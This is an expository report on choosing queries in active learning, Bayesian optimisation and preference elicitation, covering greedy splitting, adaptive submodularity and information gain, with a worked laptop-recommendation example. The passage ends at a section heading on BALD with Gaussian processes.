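# Choosing what to ask: active learning, Bayesian optimisation and the selection of preference queries

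## The setting: options, beliefs, questions and answers

Active learning, Bayesian optimisation and preference elicitation are related fields of statistics and machine learning. In all three, a learner, meaning a program that estimates something unknown from data, can ask questions, but each answer takes time, money or effort to obtain, so the learner has to choose what to ask next. In active learning, the question is usually a request for a label, such as a radiologist's verdict on one more scan. In Bayesian optimisation, it is an experiment, such as training a neural network once with particular settings and measuring how well it performs. In preference elicitation, the learner asks a person what they like, which takes their time and patience. The fields largely use different terms and different rules for choosing questions, although a robot-learning algorithm from 2012 drew on all three.

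This report uses a few terms with the same meaning across all three fields. An option is anything that could be the final choice or recommendation, such as a product, a design, a behaviour or a text. A query is an experiment or a question to a person, and it takes time, money or effort. A comparison is a query about which of two options is better. A choice query extends this to a list of k options, from which the person picks one.

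### The loop

The computer scientists Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, write out the procedure for a recommender system, a program that suggests products to a customer. With small changes it fits the other fields too:

1. Start with a belief, a probability distribution over what might be true.
2. Pick a query.
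3. Observe the answer.
4. Update the belief in the light of the answer.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop and choose the option that looks best under the current belief.

The loop may stop when the remaining uncertainty drops below a threshold, the budget for experiments runs out, or the customer finds something and leaves. The fields differ mostly in step 2.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Write h for a hypothesis, P(h) for its probability before the answer, and P(a | h) for the probability of getting answer a if h is true. The probability of h after the answer is

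P(h | a) = P(a | h) P(h) / Σ P(a | h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ and makes the new probabilities add up to one. A hypothesis under which the answer was likely gains probability at the expense of the others, and the new belief is the starting point for the next round. With a handful of hypotheses this is simple arithmetic. If the unknown can take a continuous range of values, the sum becomes an integral, and for answers to comparisons that integral rarely has a neat solution. Programs then approximate it, for instance by drawing a large sample of hypotheses and reweighting the sample after each answer.

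### What a query is for

A good query for one purpose can be a poor one for another.

Sometimes the aim is to identify the right hypothesis. An engineer tracing a fault in a circuit wants to know which component failed, and judges a test by how many components it rules out.

A buyer has the narrower goal of finding the best option. If ten hypotheses about the buyer's taste all imply the same best product, questions that only distinguish between those hypotheses are wasted. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore look for answers that improve the recommendation, rather than reducing uncertainty for its own sake. The natural measure of success here is simple regret, the utility lost by recommending the learner's current favourite instead of the true best option.

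A query can also benefit the person immediately. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a shopping tool called CritiqueShop, which shows a recommended product and several alternatives. The customer can click "I like this", which updates the program's model of the customer, or buy one of the products and leave, so the products shown are both a question and an offer. Price and Messinger (2005), in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, had already studied the offer side. A well-chosen set of products lets the customer resolve the program's remaining uncertainty by choosing one.

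The last two purposes seem to conflict. A program recommends well by using the information it already has, but it learns by asking about what is still uncertain. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) frame *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* around this tension, which the wider literature calls the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

### Utility functions and beliefs about them

A utility function u gives each option a number, its worth to the person, and a higher number means a better option. The learner does not know u. To make the problem manageable, Viappiani and Boutilier describe options by their attributes and let the person's taste be a list of weights w, one per attribute. For a car the utility might be

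u(x; w) = w₁ × fuel economy + w₂ × engine size + w₃ × colour

with a suitable numerical score for each attribute. The unknown is now three numbers, and the belief is a probability distribution over them. The expected utility of an option is its utility averaged over that belief:

EU(x) = Σ P(w) u(x; w)

Someone who had to choose at once, with no more questions, would take the option with the highest expected utility.

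The weighted sum is the simplest case. Other models multiply the attributes together, or score a product by its distance from the person's ideal. The method does require someone to choose the form of the function beforehand, because the program learns only the weights from the answers.

Viappiani and Boutilier call the assumption of a fixed u a methodological convenience. They grant that people find it hard to put numbers on their own utilities, which is a reason to ask for comparisons rather than scores. They also grant that people often work out what they want while choosing. If that happens, later answers may come from a different utility function than earlier ones, and a program that applies Bayes' rule as though u were fixed will understate the uncertainty in its conclusions.

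A belief also needs a starting distribution, and a good one can be hard to obtain. The alternative is to drop the probabilities and keep only the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far. The program then recommends the option whose worst-case loss over that set is smallest, a criterion called minimax regret. This method needs no starting distribution, but a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true utility function from the set.

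In many problems there is no obvious short list of weights. An engineer tuning a chemical process may know only that similar settings tend to give similar yields. The belief is then usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives every point a mean (the best guess of the function's value there) and a spread (the standard deviation around that guess). The values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a covariance function fixes how closely the values at two points move together. A common choice is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the points, so that nearby points have nearly equal values and distant points are almost independent. One measurement therefore changes the belief at many points. Suppose the value at some point has mean m, spread s and correlation r with the measurement, and the measurement comes out z standard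 deviations above its expected value. The mean at that point moves to m + srz and the spread shrinks to s√(1 − r²). With r = 0.8 the spread falls to 60% of its earlier value, and with r = 0 nothing changes. These formulas are exact if the measurement is a number with either no error or normally distributed error. When the answer is only that one option beats another, the program has to approximate again.

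### How people answer

Bayes' rule requires P(a | h), the probability of each answer if a given hypothesis is true. For questions about preferences, this is the response model, which gives the probability that a person with utility function u picks x when the alternative is y. Three response models are in common use.

Under the noiseless model the person always picks the better option:

P(x over y) = 1 if u(x) > u(y), and 0 if u(x) < u(y)

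with some fixed way of breaking ties. Each answer eliminates every utility function that disagrees with it. The set of hypotheses that survive all the answers so far is the version space.

The constant-error model adds a fixed chance e of a slip:

P(x over y) = 1 − e if u(x) > u(y), and e if u(x) < u(y)

with e below one half. In a choice query with k options, each of the inferior ones has probability e and the best has 1 − (k − 1)e, so longer lists produce more mistakes. At e = 0.1 the person finds the best of two options 90% of the time and the best of four only 70% of the time. No answer eliminates a hypothesis outright any more. The weakness of the model is that the size of the difference plays no part: a person is as likely to slip between a superb laptop and a useless one as between two that are nearly the same.

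Under the logistic model mistakes become rarer as the difference grows:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(u(x) − u(y))))

A larger g means fewer mistakes. At g = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as g grows without limit the model approaches the noiseless one. Viappiani and Boutilier give some example figures. If two options differ in utility by 1/g, the person picks the worse one about 27% of the time, and if they differ by 5/g, less than 1% of the time. With g = 5 and utilities between 0 and 1, a person choosing between options worth 0.66 and 0.33 gets it right 84% of the time, while the choice between options worth 1 and 0.99 is close to random. Mistakes are therefore common when options are nearly tied, but they lose little utility. The value of g has meaning only relative to the scale of u, because multiplying all the utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying g by ten.

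For k options, the logistic formula gives x a probability of exp(g u(x)) divided by the sum of exp(g u(y)) over all options y on the list. The ratio between the probabilities of any two options therefore stays the same whatever else is on the list, a property known as Luce's choice axiom. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a laptop or a tablet, and the same laptop is added in another colour. The formula now gives each of the three a probability of one third, though most people who wanted the tablet would still want it. Viappiani and Boutilier note that the axiom is among the more controversial in the theory of choice. The problem does not arise in comparisons, which involve only two options.

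The logistic model for comparisons, also called the Bradley-Terry model, is still standard. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook, treats it and Gaussian processes as foundations of the subject.

### Four laptops and three users

This example, which Viappiani and Boutilier adapted from Price and Messinger, is small enough to work out by hand. A shop has four laptops, each scored from 0 to 1 on battery life and processor speed. A customer's utility for a laptop is the weighted sum of its two scores. The customer is one of three people, each equally likely as far as the shop knows. The weights on battery and speed are (0, 1) for the video editor, who cares only about speed, (1, 0) for the traveller, who cares only about battery, and (0.52, 0.48) for the balanced user.

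| Laptop (battery, speed) | Editor | Traveller | Balanced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (0.05, 1) | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.506 | 0.519 |
| x2 (0.5, 0.6) | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.549 |
| x3 (0.6, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.551 |
| x4 (1, 0.05) | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.544 | 0.531 |

The last column is the expected utility of each laptop before any question. The best single recommendation is x3, slightly ahead of x2. (Viappiani and Boutilier begin with only the editor and the traveller, for whom x2 and x3 tie at 0.55; adding the balanced user puts x3 ahead.) But only the balanced user likes x3 best. With x3, the editor loses 0.5 compared with x1, and the traveller loses 0.4 compared with x4. The average loss is 0.3, and asking questions can recover at most that much.

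The balanced user is nearly indifferent, with only 0.046 between the best laptop and the worst. This matters as soon as answers can be wrong. Suppose the shop has asked the customer to compare x1 with x4, and the customer has picked x1. Bayes' rule gives a different belief under each response model:

| Response model | Editor | Traveller | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
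| Constant error, e = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Logistic, g = 5 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Both the traveller and the balanced user prefer x4, so if users never make mistakes, the answer x1 rules them both out. With a constant error rate, both are equally likely to have picked x1 by mistake, so their probabilities stay equal. Under the logistic model, their probabilities differ. The traveller's utility is 0.95 higher for x4, so picking x1 would be a very unlikely mistake. For the balanced user the difference is only 0.038, so picking x1 would be easy and that user's probability barely falls from one third. The shop should now recommend x1 under all three models, but the expected utility of x1 is 1 under the noiseless model, 0.87 under constant error and 0.84 under the logistic model.

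## Active learning as repeated splitting of the hypotheses

In the basic form of active learning, the learner has a pool of unlabelled inputs, every label it requests is correct, and one of its hypotheses fits all the labels. It tries to find that hypothesis with as few labels as possible. A natural method is to request, at each step, the label that comes closest to halving the version space, which is the set of hypotheses that fit the labels so far. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), Dasgupta worked out when this method saves labels and how many more it can need than the best possible strategy.

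### Binary search, and where it fails

In Dasgupta's first example, the inputs are numbers and each hypothesis is a threshold w that labels x positive if x ≥ w and negative otherwise. If the learner sorts its m unlabelled inputs in increasing order, their labels are a run of negatives followed by a run of positives, and only the changeover point is unknown. Labelling the middle input eliminates about half of the possible changeover points, the next label halves the rest, and the search ends after about log₂ m labels. With 1,000 inputs, 10 labels are enough to infer the other 990.

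The saving disappears when the inputs are m points on a circle and the hypotheses are linear separators, straight lines with positive labels on one side and negative labels on the other. A line can miss the circle, so that all m points are negative, or it can cut off a single point, so that only that one is positive. Suppose all the points are in fact negative. Each label then rules out only one of the single-point lines, so the learner has to ask about all m points before it can be sure. Even a learner that may get k of the labels wrong needs on the order of m/k queries.

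An all-negative circle is an unlucky case, though. A line can label the m points in m(m − 1) + 2 ways, and in most of these the positive points form a long arc. The learner can hit a long arc with a few queries spaced around the circle, then find each end by binary search. Averaged over all the labellings, this takes on the order of log m labels. Dasgupta therefore gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h) and judges a strategy by the average number of labels it needs. The probabilities only weight this average, so the final classifier is just as accurate if they are wrong.

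For some problems, active learning has almost no benefit, even on average. If the hypotheses are all the ways of making exactly d of the m inputs positive, the learner must find d positives that could be anywhere in the pool. When d is at least 2 and m is at least 2d, every strategy needs at least m/8 labels on average. The benefit of active learning thus ranges from an exponential saving to almost none, depending on the hypotheses and the pool.

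### The greedy rule and its guarantee

Let S be the current version space. A possible query x divides it into S+, the hypotheses that predict a positive label, and S−, those that predict a negative one. The greedy rule picks the x that maximises the smaller of p(S+) and p(S−). This method is also called generalised binary search or the splitting algorithm.

Dasgupta's main theorem compares it with the best possible strategy. If that strategy needs Q* labels on average, the greedy rule needs at most

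4 Q* ln(1 / min p(h))

where the minimum is over all the hypotheses. For N equally likely hypotheses the factor is 4 ln N, or about 28 when N is 1,000. As a forecast of performance that is weak. But the factor grows only with the logarithm of N, and the theorem holds for any hypotheses and any pool, including those for which nobody knows the best strategy. A group led by Kosaraju had proved a logarithmic bound for the same rule in 1999, in work on decision trees, as Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, point out.

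The proof starts from the amount of probability that a query can be expected to remove. With probability p(S+)/p(S) the label is positive and S− disappears, and with probability p(S−)/p(S) the reverse happens. The expected loss, which Dasgupta calls shrinkage, is

2 p(S+) p(S−) / p(S)

An even split of a version space with total probability 1 has a shrinkage of 0.5, and a 90/10 split has a shrinkage of 0.18. The shrinkage of a given query never rises as the version space gets smaller. The proof depends on this property, which some natural measures based on entropy lack.

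To identify the target, any strategy must eliminate every other hypothesis in S. These have total probability p(S)(1 − C) on average, where C is the collision probability, the chance that two hypotheses drawn at random from S are the same. If no query has a shrinkage above Δ, the strategy therefore needs at least p(S)(1 − C)/Δ queries on average. So whenever a short strategy exists, some query must have a large shrinkage, and the greedy rule will find one at least as good. Removing a fraction of about 1/Q* at each step reduces the total probability from 1 to that of a single hypothesis in about Q* ln(1/min p(h)) steps.

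The argument fails when C is large, because a single hypothesis outweighs all the others and the next few queries may remove very little. For this case, Dasgupta shows that the greedy rule either confirms or rejects the dominant hypothesis within roughly the number of queries the best strategy would need to confirm it, and that a rejection removes more than half of the remaining probability.

### What the greedy rule overlooks

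The greedy rule does not account for how one query changes the usefulness of the next. Suppose the hypotheses form several clusters, each easy to search by halving. The best strategy may start with a few queries that remove few hypotheses but identify the right cluster, while the greedy rule picks queries that remove more at once and leaves a harder search. Dasgupta used an example of this type to show that with N equally likely hypotheses, the greedy rule can need on the order of log N / log log N times as many labels as the best strategy.

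Unequal probabilities can make the gap much wider. Dasgupta proved that for every n ≥ 2 there is a problem with 2n + 1 hypotheses in which the best strategy needs fewer than 3 labels on average and the greedy rule needs at least n/2. The following construction has this property. One hypothesis, h₀, has probability 1/2, and n pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) share the other half. Each member of the first pair has probability 1/8, each member of the second has 1/16, and so on, except that the last pair repeats the probabilities of the pair before it so that the total is one. A "pair query" tests whether the target is in a particular pair. A "letter query" tests either whether the target is one of the a's or whether it is one of the b's.

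A good strategy asks the two letter queries first. Half the time both answers are no, and the target is h₀. Otherwise the learner works through the pairs in order, which takes fewer than two further queries on average. The overall average is below 2.75. The greedy rule chooses the query with the most probability on the smaller side of its split. That probability is 1/4 for both the a's and the first pair, so a slight change in the probabilities is enough to make the rule choose the pair. If the answer is no, the remaining a's and the second pair are nearly tied at 1/8, and the rule chooses the pair again. When the target is h₀, the rule goes through all n pairs, so with n = 100 it averages at least 50 queries.

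Here the letter query removes no more probability than the pair query, but it removes far more hypotheses. Zhuo and Nagarajan's rule therefore picks the query with the largest expected number of eliminated hypotheses per unit of cost. With n = 100 there are 201 hypotheses, of which the letter query eliminates 100.25 on average and the first pair query only 51.25, so the rule correctly starts with the letter query. Zhuo and Nagarajan prove that its expected cost is at most 8(1 + ln N) times the optimum, whatever the probabilities, the query costs and the number of possible answers. For this example their factor is about 50, compared with 280 from Dasgupta's theorem, which gives a larger factor because the last pair has a tiny probability. Only the constant in their bound can be improved, because guaranteeing a factor below ln N is NP-hard in general.

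### Tighter guarantees for equally likely hypotheses

If the hypotheses are equally likely, the queries cost the same and each has two possible answers, Dasgupta's upper bound for the old greedy rule can be improved. Li, Liang and Mussmann proved in 2020 that the rule's factor is at most on the order of log N / log log N. Dasgupta's example with the clusters reaches that order, so the rule's worst-case factor in this setting is now known up to a constant.

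The newest algorithm, from Szyfelbein (2026), *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, chooses several queries at a time, because sometimes a small group of queries removes many hypotheses when no single query would. Suppose we follow the best strategy, always taking the answer that leaves the most hypotheses, until at most half of them can remain. The queries along this path cost no more in total than the best strategy does in its worst case, and together they divide the hypotheses into parts no larger than half the original set. The algorithm finds a group that is nearly as good, asks its queries one by one until few enough hypotheses are left, and repeats the process on those. The number of rounds grows with log N, which gives a total cost below 3.65 log₂ N times the optimum in the worst case and below 7.3 log₂ N times the optimum on average, with all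 hypotheses weighted equally.

The second factor is about 10.5 ln N when converted to natural logarithms, so the guarantee for the average case alone is weaker than some older ones. The algorithm's advantages are a short proof and a single strategy that covers both the average and the worst case.

It is not known whether a fast algorithm can stay within a constant factor of the optimum when the hypotheses are equally likely. Szyfelbein notes that Li, Liang and Mussmann have a slower algorithm that does.

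### Counting pairs: the splitting index

These bounds are all for finding the exact labelling of a pool. In practice a classifier with a small error rate is usually enough, so there is no need to separate two hypotheses that nearly always agree. Dasgupta's 2005 follow-up paper, *Coarse Sample Complexity Bounds for Active Learning*, deals with this by counting pairs of hypotheses.

Define the distance between two hypotheses as the probability that they label a random input differently. Take any finite set E of pairs of hypotheses. Whichever label a query x receives, a pair survives only if both of its members predicted that label. The query ρ-splits E if

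max(number of pairs in E with both members in S+, number with both in S−) ≤ (1 − ρ) |E|

An input ρ-splits a set of pairs of hypotheses if either answer breaks up at least a fraction ρ of the pairs. A set of hypotheses is (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable if, for every finite set E of pairs that are more than ε apart, a random input ρ-splits E with probability at least τ. The splitting index ρ measures how much progress a well-chosen query guarantees. The smaller τ is, the more unlabelled inputs the learner may have to look through to find such a query. Once no pair more than ε apart is left, every surviving hypothesis is within ε of the target and the learner can stop.

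The two opening examples are at opposite ends of this scale. For thresholds, each pair corresponds to an interval on the line, and some query always has at most half of the intervals entirely to its left and at most half entirely to its right, so ρ = 1/2. For the circle, the all-negative labelling forms m pairs, one with each line that cuts off a single point. A negative answer breaks up only one of these pairs, so ρ = 1/m.

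If the hypotheses around the target are splittable with index ρ at every scale down to the desired accuracy, Dasgupta's upper bound on the number of labels is on the order of d/ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of hypotheses is. For linear separators through the origin, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, ρ is at least a constant that does not depend on d. The number of labels then grows in proportion to d, apart from factors logarithmic in 1/ε, whereas labelling random inputs requires about d/ε labels. These separators avoid the trouble with the circle because a line through the centre always makes half of the circle positive.

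### Diminishing returns

Shrinkage can only fall as the version space gets smaller, and Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, built a general theory on this kind of property. Let f measure the learner's progress, for example as the total probability of the hypotheses eliminated so far. Let ψ be the queries and answers up to now, and let Δ(x | ψ) be the expected increase in f from asking x next. The function f is adaptive submodular if

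Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all of ψ and possibly more. A query can then never become more useful by being postponed. Eliminated probability satisfies the condition when answers are noiseless, and researchers later used the idea for robots that learn from human comparisons.

If f is adaptive submodular and answers never reduce it on average, a learner with a fixed budget of k queries can choose them greedily and achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected progress of the best k-query strategy. With 3k greedy queries, the learner achieves at least 95% of that same progress. The guarantee is of little use for the final stages of a search, however, because a strategy that has eliminated 63% of the probability may still be far from identifying the correct hypothesis.

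The second consequence, about the cost of reaching a goal, has had to be corrected, as Harris and Nagarajan (2024) recount in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*. Suppose f takes whole-number values and the learner stops when f reaches G. Golovin and Krause first claimed that the greedy strategy costs at most 1 + ln G times the optimum. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and Golovin and Krause replaced the bound with its square, (1 + ln G)².

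Harris and Nagarajan then disproved that bound too, using a problem with only four queries. Four hidden coins each show heads with probability 1 − p, and the learner needs one query to succeed. Query a succeeds if coin 1 or coin 2 shows heads, query b does the same for coins 3 and 4, and query c for coins 1 and 3. Each costs 1. Query d always succeeds but costs 1/(1 − p). The best order is a, b, d, stopping at the first success. At the start, a, b and c look equally good, so the greedy strategy may begin with c. If c fails, coins 1 and 3 are both tails, so a and b can each succeed through only one remaining coin. At p = 0.7221 the greedy strategy costs 15% more than the best one, and a computer search found a similar problem with a gap of 30%. Since G = 1 in these problems, both earlier formulas imply that the greedy strategy is optimal.

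*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proves that a bound of 4(1 + ln G) still holds. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) gave an earlier bound that is also logarithmic but grows with the number of available queries. The result for splitting hypotheses holds despite the error, because it follows from Dasgupta's theorem. With L = ln(1/min p(h)), Golovin and Krause's factor for generalised binary search is (L + 1)² and Dasgupta's is 4L. Golovin and Krause's factor minus Dasgupta's is (L − 1)², which is never negative, so Dasgupta's bound is always at least as tight.

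Adaptive submodularity also speeds up the search for the most even split, which can be slow. An old value of Δ(x | ψ) remains an upper bound on the current one, so a program can skip every query whose old value is below the best value recomputed so far. Golovin and Krause measured speed-ups of roughly 4 to 40 times on two sensor-selection problems. For version spaces too large to list, *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method that uses ApproxMC, an approximate counting program, to estimate how many of the remaining trees would output 0 and how many would output 1 for each possible input. The method then queries the input whose smaller count is largest.

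### When a nearly even split always exists

The guarantees so far compare the greedy rule with the best strategy, which may itself need many queries. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) looks for conditions under which the greedy rule needs few queries for every target.

We can group the queries into cells so that each hypothesis assigns the same answer, +1 or −1, to every query in a cell. Two cells are k-neighbours if at most k hypotheses assign them different answers, and the problem is k-neighbourly if a chain of k-neighbours connects every pair of cells. If most hypotheses assign +1 to one cell and most assign −1 to another, the majority must change somewhere along the chain between them. Because at most k answers change at each step, the split is almost even near that point.

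Nowak also needs to exclude hypotheses that give nearly the same answer everywhere. The coherence parameter c* does this. Choose probabilities for the cells so that the average answer of every hypothesis is as close to zero as possible; c* is the largest average, ignoring its sign, that remains. The greedy rule then needs at most

log N / log(1/λ), with λ = max((1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2))

queries, rounded up. If the learner may query any point in space, linear separators have c* = 0 and k = 1, and λ is 2/3. For 1,000 hypotheses that makes 18 queries at most, where even perfect halving would take 10.

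This does not contradict the circle example, because the learner there could only ask about the m points in its pool. A point far outside the circle lies on the positive side of about half of the lines that cut off one point, so a learner allowed to ask about such points can search by halving. Dasgupta warns that inputs invented by the learner can look unnatural and bewildering to the person labelling them, and may come from a part of the input space that hardly matters for accuracy.

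### Wrong answers

The simplest protection against wrong labels is to repeat each query and take a majority vote. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, independently of one another, and the final result must be correct with 99% probability. If the search takes 18 steps, eleven answers per step are enough, for a total of 198 queries.

Nowak gets a better guarantee by keeping every hypothesis and changing its weight. After each answer, the program multiplies the weights of the hypotheses that predicted it by 1 − β and the others by β, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If β equalled the true error rate, this would be Bayes' rule under the constant-error model. Nowak sets β somewhat higher so that the program does not react too strongly to any one answer. The program usually asks the query that divides the total weight most evenly, but occasionally it chooses at random between two neighbouring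 cells where the weights favour opposite answers.

For 1-neighbourly problems, the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis after n queries is at most N exp(−rn). With a maximum error rate of α, the constant is

r = min((1 − c*)/2, 1/4) × (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β)

For linear separators with α = 0.1, the best choice is β = 0.25, which gives r = 0.1. With 1,000 hypotheses, 116 queries are then enough for 99% confidence.

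The guarantee weakens quickly as answers become less reliable. At an error rate of 49%, the same calculation gives about 230,000 queries. In the logistic model from the previous section, people comparing two nearly equal options err almost that often. Nowak's α is the error rate of the worst query available, so near-ties make the bound almost useless for preference questions, even if the learner could avoid most of them.

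The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. A person who misjudges an option may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case repeating the question adds nothing. Golovin and Krause call this persistent noise. In 2010, two groups, one including them, found the first algorithms with proven guarantees under this kind of noise. The number of questions these algorithms ask is within a squared logarithmic factor of the optimum.

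Nowak suggests a safeguard in case none of the hypotheses is right. The learner divides its query budget into three equal parts. It uses the first to select a candidate by splitting, and the second to select the hypothesis with the fewest errors on random queries. It spends the third on random queries where the two candidates disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes. With n queries in total, the chosen hypothesis has an expected error rate at most √(3/n) above that of the better candidate. This bound is 0.1 for 300 queries, so the safeguard is only very useful when labels are fairly plentiful.

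### Splitting the laptop customers

The laptop shop has three equally likely hypotheses about its customer, and with four laptops it can ask six different comparisons. Using the utilities of Viappiani and Boutilier and assuming noiseless answers, the comparisons divide the customers as follows:

| Comparison | Prefer the first laptop | Prefer the second laptop |
|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | Editor | Traveller, balanced |
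| x1 or x3 | Editor | Traveller, balanced |
| x1 or x4 | Editor | Traveller, balanced |
| x2 or x3 | Editor | Traveller, balanced |
| x2 or x4 | Editor, balanced | Traveller |
| x3 or x4 | Editor, balanced | Traveller |

Four of the comparisons isolate the editor, two isolate the traveller, and none isolates the balanced user. Each splits the customers one against two, with a shrinkage of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the greedy rule ranks them equally. Counting eliminated hypotheses does not break the tie either, since the expected number is always 4/3. If the shop only wants to know which kind of customer it has, all six comparisons are equally good first questions. Each identifies the customer immediately one time in three and otherwise leaves one more question to ask, for an average of 5/3 questions.

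The shop wants to sell the right laptop, and the balanced user, who is nearly indifferent, matters much less for that than the other two. The splitting rule does not account for this difference, because it uses the utilities only to predict the answers.

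## Information gain: how much an answer is expected to tell

When people can make mistakes, an answer usually shifts probability between hypotheses without eliminating any, so the learner needs to measure how much the shift is worth. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He had in mind experiments that people run to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision.

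The measure starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a belief:

H(h) = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With N equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is log₂ N, which is 1.585 bits for the three laptop customers and about 10 bits for 1,000 hypotheses. If one of two hypotheses has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.469 bits. The entropy is zero when the learner is certain.

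The information gain of a query is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

IG = H(h) − Σ P(a) H(h | a)

Suppose a shop is 90% sure that a customer prefers light laptops to powerful ones, which is an entropy of 0.469 bits. It asks the customer directly, and customers give the wrong answer 10% of the time. The answer "light" has a probability of 0.82, raises the shop's confidence to 98.8% and leaves 0.095 bits of entropy. The answer "powerful" has a probability of 0.18 and makes the two preferences equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.258 bits, and the information gain is 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits.

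The answer "powerful" leaves the shop less certain than before. Any single answer can increase uncertainty, but the average uncertainty over the possible answers is never higher than it was before the question. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) traces this result about the average to Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions.

### Computing the gain from the answers

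Bayes' rule gives a second way to calculate the same number. It implies that P(h | a)/P(h) = P(a | h)/P(a), and information gain is the average logarithm of this ratio over all combinations of hypothesis and answer. We can therefore replace the left-hand ratio with the right-hand one:

IG = Σ P(h) P(a | h) log₂ (P(h | a)/P(h))
= Σ P(h) P(a | h) log₂ (P(a | h)/P(a))
= H(a) − Σ P(h) H(a | h)

H(a) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The sum after it is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right hypothesis, so it measures only noise. In the example, an answer with an 18% chance of being "powerful" has an entropy of 0.680 bits. Even if the shop knew the customer's taste, the customer would still answer wrongly 10% of the time, which accounts for 0.469 bits. The difference is again 0.211 bits.

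The formula based on answers is easier to compute. With 100 options there are 4,950 possible comparisons, each with two answers. Under the original definition, a program would have to work out 9,900 new beliefs, and the entropy of each, before asking its first question. The formula based on answers needs only the current belief and the entropies of two-way answers. It also works when the unknown is a whole function, as with a Gaussian process, for which the entropy of the belief is not well defined.

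In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) built an algorithm on this formula called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). A question is informative when each hypothesis predicts the answer with confidence but the predictions disagree.

### Two kinds of coin toss

A learner may be unable to predict a person's answer because it has not learned the person's taste, or because the person has no preference. Suppose a food-delivery app assigns equal probability to a customer loving spicy food and avoiding it. The app can ask the customer to choose between two nearly identical salads, or between a curry and plain noodles.

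| | Two similar salads | Curry or plain noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a spice lover picks the first | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that a spice avoider picks the first | 50% | 5% |
| Chance overall | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy from noise alone | 1 bit | 0.286 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

Both answers are a coin toss to the app, but only the answer about the curry tells it anything.

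A popular rule called uncertainty sampling ignores the difference. It picks the query whose answer is hardest to predict, which amounts to maximising H(a) without subtracting the noise. The two queries in the table tie under this rule. If the app is 60% sure that the customer loves spice, the entropy of the answer about the curry falls to 0.976 bits, and uncertainty sampling picks the salads. The answer about the salads doesn't change the app's belief, so the rule picks them again next time. The information gain is still higher for the curry, at 0.690 bits compared with zero for the salads.

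Houlsby and colleagues found this weakness in an artificial data set with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Uncertainty sampling and query by committee both did poorly on it. In query by committee, a sample of hypotheses votes on each possible query, and the learner asks the one with the most even vote. The votes ignore confidence, so a hypothesis that gives an answer a 51% chance counts as much as one that gives it 99%.

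Whether BALD does better than uncertainty sampling depends on the data. On many of the real data sets that Houlsby and colleagues tried, uncertainty sampling did as well as BALD, which suggests that those sets contained little noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports experiments in which BALD did better. In a comparison from *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), uncertainty sampling reached a final accuracy of 63.4%, against 62.8% for BALD and 61.9% for random selection.

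### Noiseless answers and the laptops

If people never make mistakes, the hypothesis determines the answer, so the noise term is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the split. For two possible answers, this entropy rises as the split becomes more even. Maximising information gain therefore picks the same query as the greedy splitting rule, and Dasgupta's guarantee applies to both.

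With three or more possible answers, maximising information gain and minimising the largest remaining part can select different queries. A query that divides the probability 50/50/0 has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that divides it 60/20/20 has 1.37 bits. The first rule therefore selects the 60/20/20 query, while the second selects the 50/50/0 query because its largest part is 50% rather than 60%.

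With their one-against-two splits, the six laptop comparisons each yield 0.918 of the 1.585 bits, so they tie again.

The tie disappears under the logistic response model. With g = 5, comparing x1 with x4 yields 0.62 bits, the most of any pair, while comparing x2 with x3 yields only 0.03 bits. The editor and the traveller each see a large difference in utility between x1 and x4, so they almost never pick the worse laptop. The difference between x2 and x3 is only 0.1, and they pick the worse one 38% of the time. Large differences in utility raise the information gain only because they make the answers more reliable. The formula does not measure whether an answer would improve the shop's recommendation.

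### BALD with Gaussian processes

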